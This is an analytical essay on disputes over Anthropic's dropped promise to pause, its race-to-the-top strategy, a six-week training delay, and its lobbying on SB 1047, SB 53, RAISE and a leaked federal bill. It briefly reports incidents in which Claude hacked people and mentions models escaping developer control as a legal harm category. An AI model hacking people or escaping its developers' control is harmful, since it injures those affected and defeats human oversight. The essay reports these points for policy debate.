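Mowshowitz thought it was better for Anthropic to withdraw its promises openly than to break them silently later, and added that essentially nobody wanted it to pause merely because it had once said it would. But people had relied on those promises, and Mowshowitz argued that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. Oliver Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise.

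Karnofsky had conceded that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that this was Anthropic's fault. Habryka replied that employees had said exactly that in more than a dozen conversations, which came about because Habryka was asking about the alleged promise not to push the frontier. In almost every one, employees contrasted any vague assurances about the frontier with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that Habryka should hold the company to. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, similarly said that in 2022 Anthropic employees offered restraint about the frontier as a reason to worry less, that they then offered the RSP, and that Anthropic has now given up both.

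Habryka's conversations were private, but Hubinger made a similar case in public. When someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them. He added that he had always said RSPs would work mainly by turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

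The policy's wording supports Hubinger, since Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. Karnofsky also said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. But Hubinger's comment is a good example of how employees spoke about the RSP, and Habryka points out that employees benefited, because a binding promise to stop made it easier to justify working at Anthropic. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favorable the conditions for policy and coordination would be by now, which explains why Anthropic changed its mind but not why its staff had sounded so certain.

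### Calvin's list and Amodei's

By the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei himself had argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's recent actions and asked what kind of company it really was. Amodei wrote a long reply, and Mowshowitz summarized the exchange.

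Four items on Calvin's list were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and said they predated his call for a slowdown. Calvin also listed version 3.0 of the RSP and a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

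Amodei was more apologetic about the remaining three, taking responsibility for them and agreeing that Anthropic could have handled them better. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic had blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked people. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place" and shared a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

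Amodei restated his case for the race to the top and gave his own list of choices that had cost Anthropic commercially. They include its support for SB 53 (California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency), strict filters against biological weapons, a clash with the Department of War, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

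Most of these choices lost Anthropic money or political favor. But the critics ask whether it would give up its lead, and a company can turn away many customers and still have the best model. Holding back Mythos comes closer to what they want, though a developer can keep a model from the public and still use it for research.

### How much safety a lead could buy

Racing to make AI safer only makes sense if the leader eventually uses its lead for safety. Anthropic commits to this in the first promise of its appendix, which matches the plan CA23 inferred from its conduct, though CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. CA23 concedes that the strategy might be the best one if there is hardly any risk of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but in that case Anthropic would not need the extra time for safety.

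If the risk is serious, a month is probably far too short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded. The group thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. It concludes that countries probably have to coordinate, since the US is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

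Shaya Zarkesh, the former team leader, thinks Anthropic's belief that it should lead gradually changed the company. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed that any decision that risked falling behind needed such a strong case. In the letter, Zarkesh blames Anthropic for pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and for helping China through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Zarkesh does not estimate how much faster the race has become.

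Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation. Companies that agree to slow down have to trust each other, because even with outside evaluators there will be ambiguous cases. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its rivals makes this harder, and that the company will always be able to find reasonable objections to a particular limit. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch". On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game. This was more cooperative than Zarkesh had feared, though Kaplan's objection was the kind Zarkesh had predicted.

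Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 despite putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. Carlsmith did not think that Anthropic or any other company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, but thought that helping to shape Claude's character could still do a lot of good. Someone could accept this reason for taking a particular job while agreeing with Samin about the rest of the company.

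Anthropic has slowed down once without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Six weeks is longer than the lead CA23 expects, and Zarkesh counts the delay as a meaningful sacrifice. The delay is evidence against the claim that Anthropic will slow down only if others do.

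The effect seems to be small, though. According to the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so much of its progress is not delayed. Lifland is more positive about the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly to being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice to itself, but a six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing, falls far short of that.

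## How lobbying is said to leave the race unregulated

Holden Karnofsky defended dropping the promise to stop partly by arguing that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. If he is right, laws that bind every developer matter more. The critics say Anthropic has repeatedly tried to weaken such laws.

Suppose thorough safety tests take two months. A company that runs them by choice falls two months behind any rival that skips them, but if a law makes everyone run them, nobody gains by leaving them out. Anthropic (2025) accepted this reasoning when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". But a law removes the incentive to skip only the precautions it requires. Most of the argument about Anthropic's lobbying is over which precautions the law should require, and whether a government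 should be allowed to step in before a disaster.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered many of the models that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, much like Anthropic's RSP but legally binding.

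The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It also had to specify the tests and what counted as passing, describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and say when the developer would shut the model down. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required cloud-computing providers to verify their customers' identities.

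California's attorney general could have sued over any breach, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone. This is pre-harm enforcement, a state's power to penalize or stop unsafe conduct before it causes a disaster.

### Anthropic's requests

In July 2024, Anthropic's state and local policy lead sent a California legislator a seven-page letter offering support if the legislature amended the bill. Anthropic urged lawmakers to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Under its proposal, the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened, and a company's liability would then depend partly on how good its protocol had been. Anthropic also wanted to remove the new agency, the customer checks and the whistleblower protections from the bill.

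A developer worth $5 billion, whose protocol consists of one trivial test, might release a model that can help hackers shut down a power grid. Under the original bill, the attorney general could have sued at once, before any hacker had tried this, and asked a court to have the model shut down. Anthropic's version would have made the attorney general wait until an attack was imminent or over.

In one LessWrong commenter's example, the threat of a later lawsuit might still make the developer careful if an attack would cost $1 billion, because the developer could pay that and would want to avoid it. But if an attack would cost $400 billion, the developer could pay only about 1% of the damage before it went bankrupt. The commenter preferred the approach used for nuclear plants, whose operators can face penalties for unsafe practices even if nothing goes wrong. Another commenter suggested compulsory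 insurance, which would work only if insurers priced the risk accurately and the first catastrophes were small enough for them to survive.

Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was. Its leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, the first policy of its kind, and still found "many ambiguities" when they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic feared that an agency with no experience building frontier models would demand the wrong things and might harm startups. Mikhail Samin answers that the bill's requirements covered only frontier developers, and that a government can hire competent people, as the UK did for its AI Security Institute.

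Anthropic's argument is good against detailed technical rules, but SB 1047 left each company to write its own protocol. When Anthropic asked for "very adaptable regulation", Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill was already "about as flexible as I can imagine a law being here". Still, the bill would have given the state some say over whether a protocol was adequate, and Anthropic wanted to postpone that.

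Raymond Arnold accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it said nobody knew enough about good protocols to regulate them, yet wanted liability to depend on the quality of a company's protocol. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Arnold suggests, since a court ruling after a disaster would know more than a regulator would beforehand. But the court would still have to decide what a sensible company should have done at the time, and it would have no specialist agency to consult.

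A LessWrong writer who went through Anthropic's requests one by one was more ambivalent. The writer saw the power to sue over a bad plan as the bill's main means of preventing catastrophe, but also as a way for the state to impose needless costs. The writer thought dropping the customer checks was fine if federal rules already covered them. The writer found the whistleblower request harder to defend, because it would let a company forbid employees to tell the attorney general about a model they had good reason to think dangerous. Anthropic also objected to publishing repeatable tests, but the writer doubted that a company could reliably carry out a procedure it couldn't describe precisely. The writer was unsure whether the bill was good on balance, but wouldn't have expected these changes from someone trying to prevent an irreversible disaster.

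Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, called Anthropic's amendments "a cynical procedural move" because they touched on the business of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each one another chance to kill the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to "refocus the bill on frontier AI safety" and that the existing version "could blunt America's competitive edge in AI development".

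### A letter without formal support

Wiener amended the bill that August, partly on Anthropic's advice. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. But an existing state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, and the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. The reckless developer in the example could therefore still have had to withdraw its model.

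On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was "not certain of this". As Campus Technology reported, he welcomed the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest with the public about it. He remained worried about the auditing rules, court orders issued before any harm had occurred, customer checks, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he thought people could abuse. He expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers judiciously.

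Some LessWrong readers liked this letter much better than the first. One endorsed the bill and suspected that conflicts of interest had kept Anthropic from doing the same, but still called the letter "thoughtful and helpful". Another could not see how a company that expected dangerous capabilities in perhaps one to three years could object to enforcement before harm occurs. A third suggested that Anthropic might think federal agencies could deal with the danger better than a state could. But Amodei had written that he doubted Congress would act in time.

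Samin counted five requests in the first letter that the legislature had met in full and three that it had met in part. It did not meet the request for more time to report incidents. Anthropic had described the final bill as "halfway" between the original and what it wanted. The count depends on what qualifies as a partial concession, since Amodei still listed the customer checks and whistleblower protections among his complaints. But even with a generous allowance for this, Anthropic got more than half of what it asked for.

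Samin's more serious complaint is that formal support never followed. People who write to the governor's office about a bill are supposed to state their position in the subject line so that staff can sort the letters. Anthropic did this in July but not in August. Samin thinks the vagueness was useful because Anthropic could tell Amazon, a major investor, that it had not supported the bill while telling its own staff that it had. This is a guess about motive, and the trade press did report the August letter as "cautious support".

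Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A commenter who defended Anthropic said it had been trying to turn "a strong but non-viable bill" into a weaker one that could pass. The veto makes it hard to believe the stronger version would have become law, but it also means the concessions gained nothing. Another participant asked why Anthropic could not have said the original bill was better while accepting a compromise.

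OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Samin acknowledges that the other AI companies behaved much worse than Anthropic, and he gives Anthropic and xAI some credit for undermining predictions that the bill would ruin the industry. But he says that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, and that it behaved better than its rivals only because its staff pushed back. Apart from the committee maneuver, these claims rest on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's defender called both of them false. Samin also cites unnamed sources for his claims that Anthropic privately opposed mandatory scaling policies in Europe, and that in December 2024 its co-founder Jack Clark pressed a congressman, Jay Obernolte, to override state AI laws. He says he has seen documents supporting some of his sources' claims. The evidence for the letters and the tally is much better, because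 anyone can read the letters and compare them with the bill.

### New York and California in 2025

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Clark criticized its definitions as broad and unclear, and warned that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies".

A defender of the bill replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power to train a frontier model. Courts typically reserved the largest fines for severe violations, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matched the one for cyberattacks in financial services. Samin calls Clark's remark a lie. Few readers would call a company with a $100 million training budget "smaller", though Clark may have meant small compared with Google. Lobbyists were already attacking the bill as a burden on startups.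 The complaint about vague definitions is more reasonable, since a company needs to know what would break the law.

The same year, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, though he wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency". In July 2023 he had told the Senate that the law should require testing and auditing at checkpoints during training, and require models to meet set standards before release. Samin sees this change as a retreat, and the two positions are far apart.

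On 8 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's second attempt after SB 1047, which became law later that month. The law makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on their assessments before releasing powerful new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, but only when they report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Anthropic preferred this to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the law would formalize what it and many rivals already did.

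SB 53 allows some enforcement before harm occurs, because a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework. A developer with only one trivial test would have to disclose that publicly and could be fined for skipping it, but the law largely lets developers choose their tests. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after technology industry lobbying.

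CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This supports Anthropic's argument that it was aiming for what could pass. But what can pass depends partly on what AI companies will support, so it is not entirely outside Anthropic's control.

### The leaked federal bill

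By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for more than transparency. Quartz (2026) reported that the company called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and said state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

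On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft required independent evaluators to check developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

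Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that FRONTIER would set standards for evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Competition among evaluators would then weaken the checks meant to restrain the race among developers. Hashim did credit the draft with improvements on company security, on models escaping containment, and on the risks of automating AI research.

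Both bills would have preempted SB 53 and RAISE, meaning that federal law would override these state laws, but left child safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, who later questioned Amodei about the draft, thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. A court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer and users, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

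Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. He said the draft turned some of Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Anthropic would accept preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, but some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. Cimino admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

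In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this was better than defending the text but still inadequate. People who circulate a bill show what they would settle for, and Mowshowitz did not think this bill came close to a very strong standard.

Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed most about blocking models. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical hazards, but with safeguards against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without warning the employer. Mowshowitz also noted that the government would probably see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab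 had chosen.

Cimino said Anthropic had copied the damage thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz agreed that they had always been a compromise with industry.

### Binding rules or particular designs

The main measures differ most in what they would let a government do about the reckless developer before any harm.

| Measure | Power before harm | Anthropic's position |
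|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, original | Sue over an inadequate protocol | Asked for major changes |
| SB 1047, amended | Seek a court order; narrower penalties | Favorable on balance, no formal support |
| SB 53 | Fine a company for breaking its own framework | Endorsed it |
| Leaked federal draft | Ask a court to block a model if catastrophe is imminent | Wrote it |

Anthropic has supported some binding rules. It endorsed SB 53 while the bill was still before the legislature, and its own draft would have made outside evaluation compulsory. But it has resisted letting a government decide that a company's precautions are inadequate before a disaster is close. In July 2024 it wanted the attorney general to wait until harm was imminent, and its 2026 draft set a similar condition for blocking a model.

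Anthropic has also been inconsistent about flexibility. It objected to SB 1047 partly because the science was changing so fast, and when it endorsed SB 53, it said regulators should be able to update the rules. But Hashim found that the leaked draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could have tightened the rules.

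A dispute with the US government may help explain the high bar in the draft. Earlier in 2026, the government used an export control directive to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even Mowshowitz, who wants the government to have a formal power to block models, called the way it did so "terrible". The episode gave Anthropic good reason to want a judge involved, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had asked for much the same limit two years earlier.

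The lobbying's effect on the law is much harder to judge. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after the amendments, and RAISE became law despite Clark's criticism. Samin says Anthropic's early opposition made some organizations sympathetic to SB 1047 less willing to spend money and effort on it, but he does not name them. He says Anthropic's overall effect on the chance of Newsom signing the bill is unclear.
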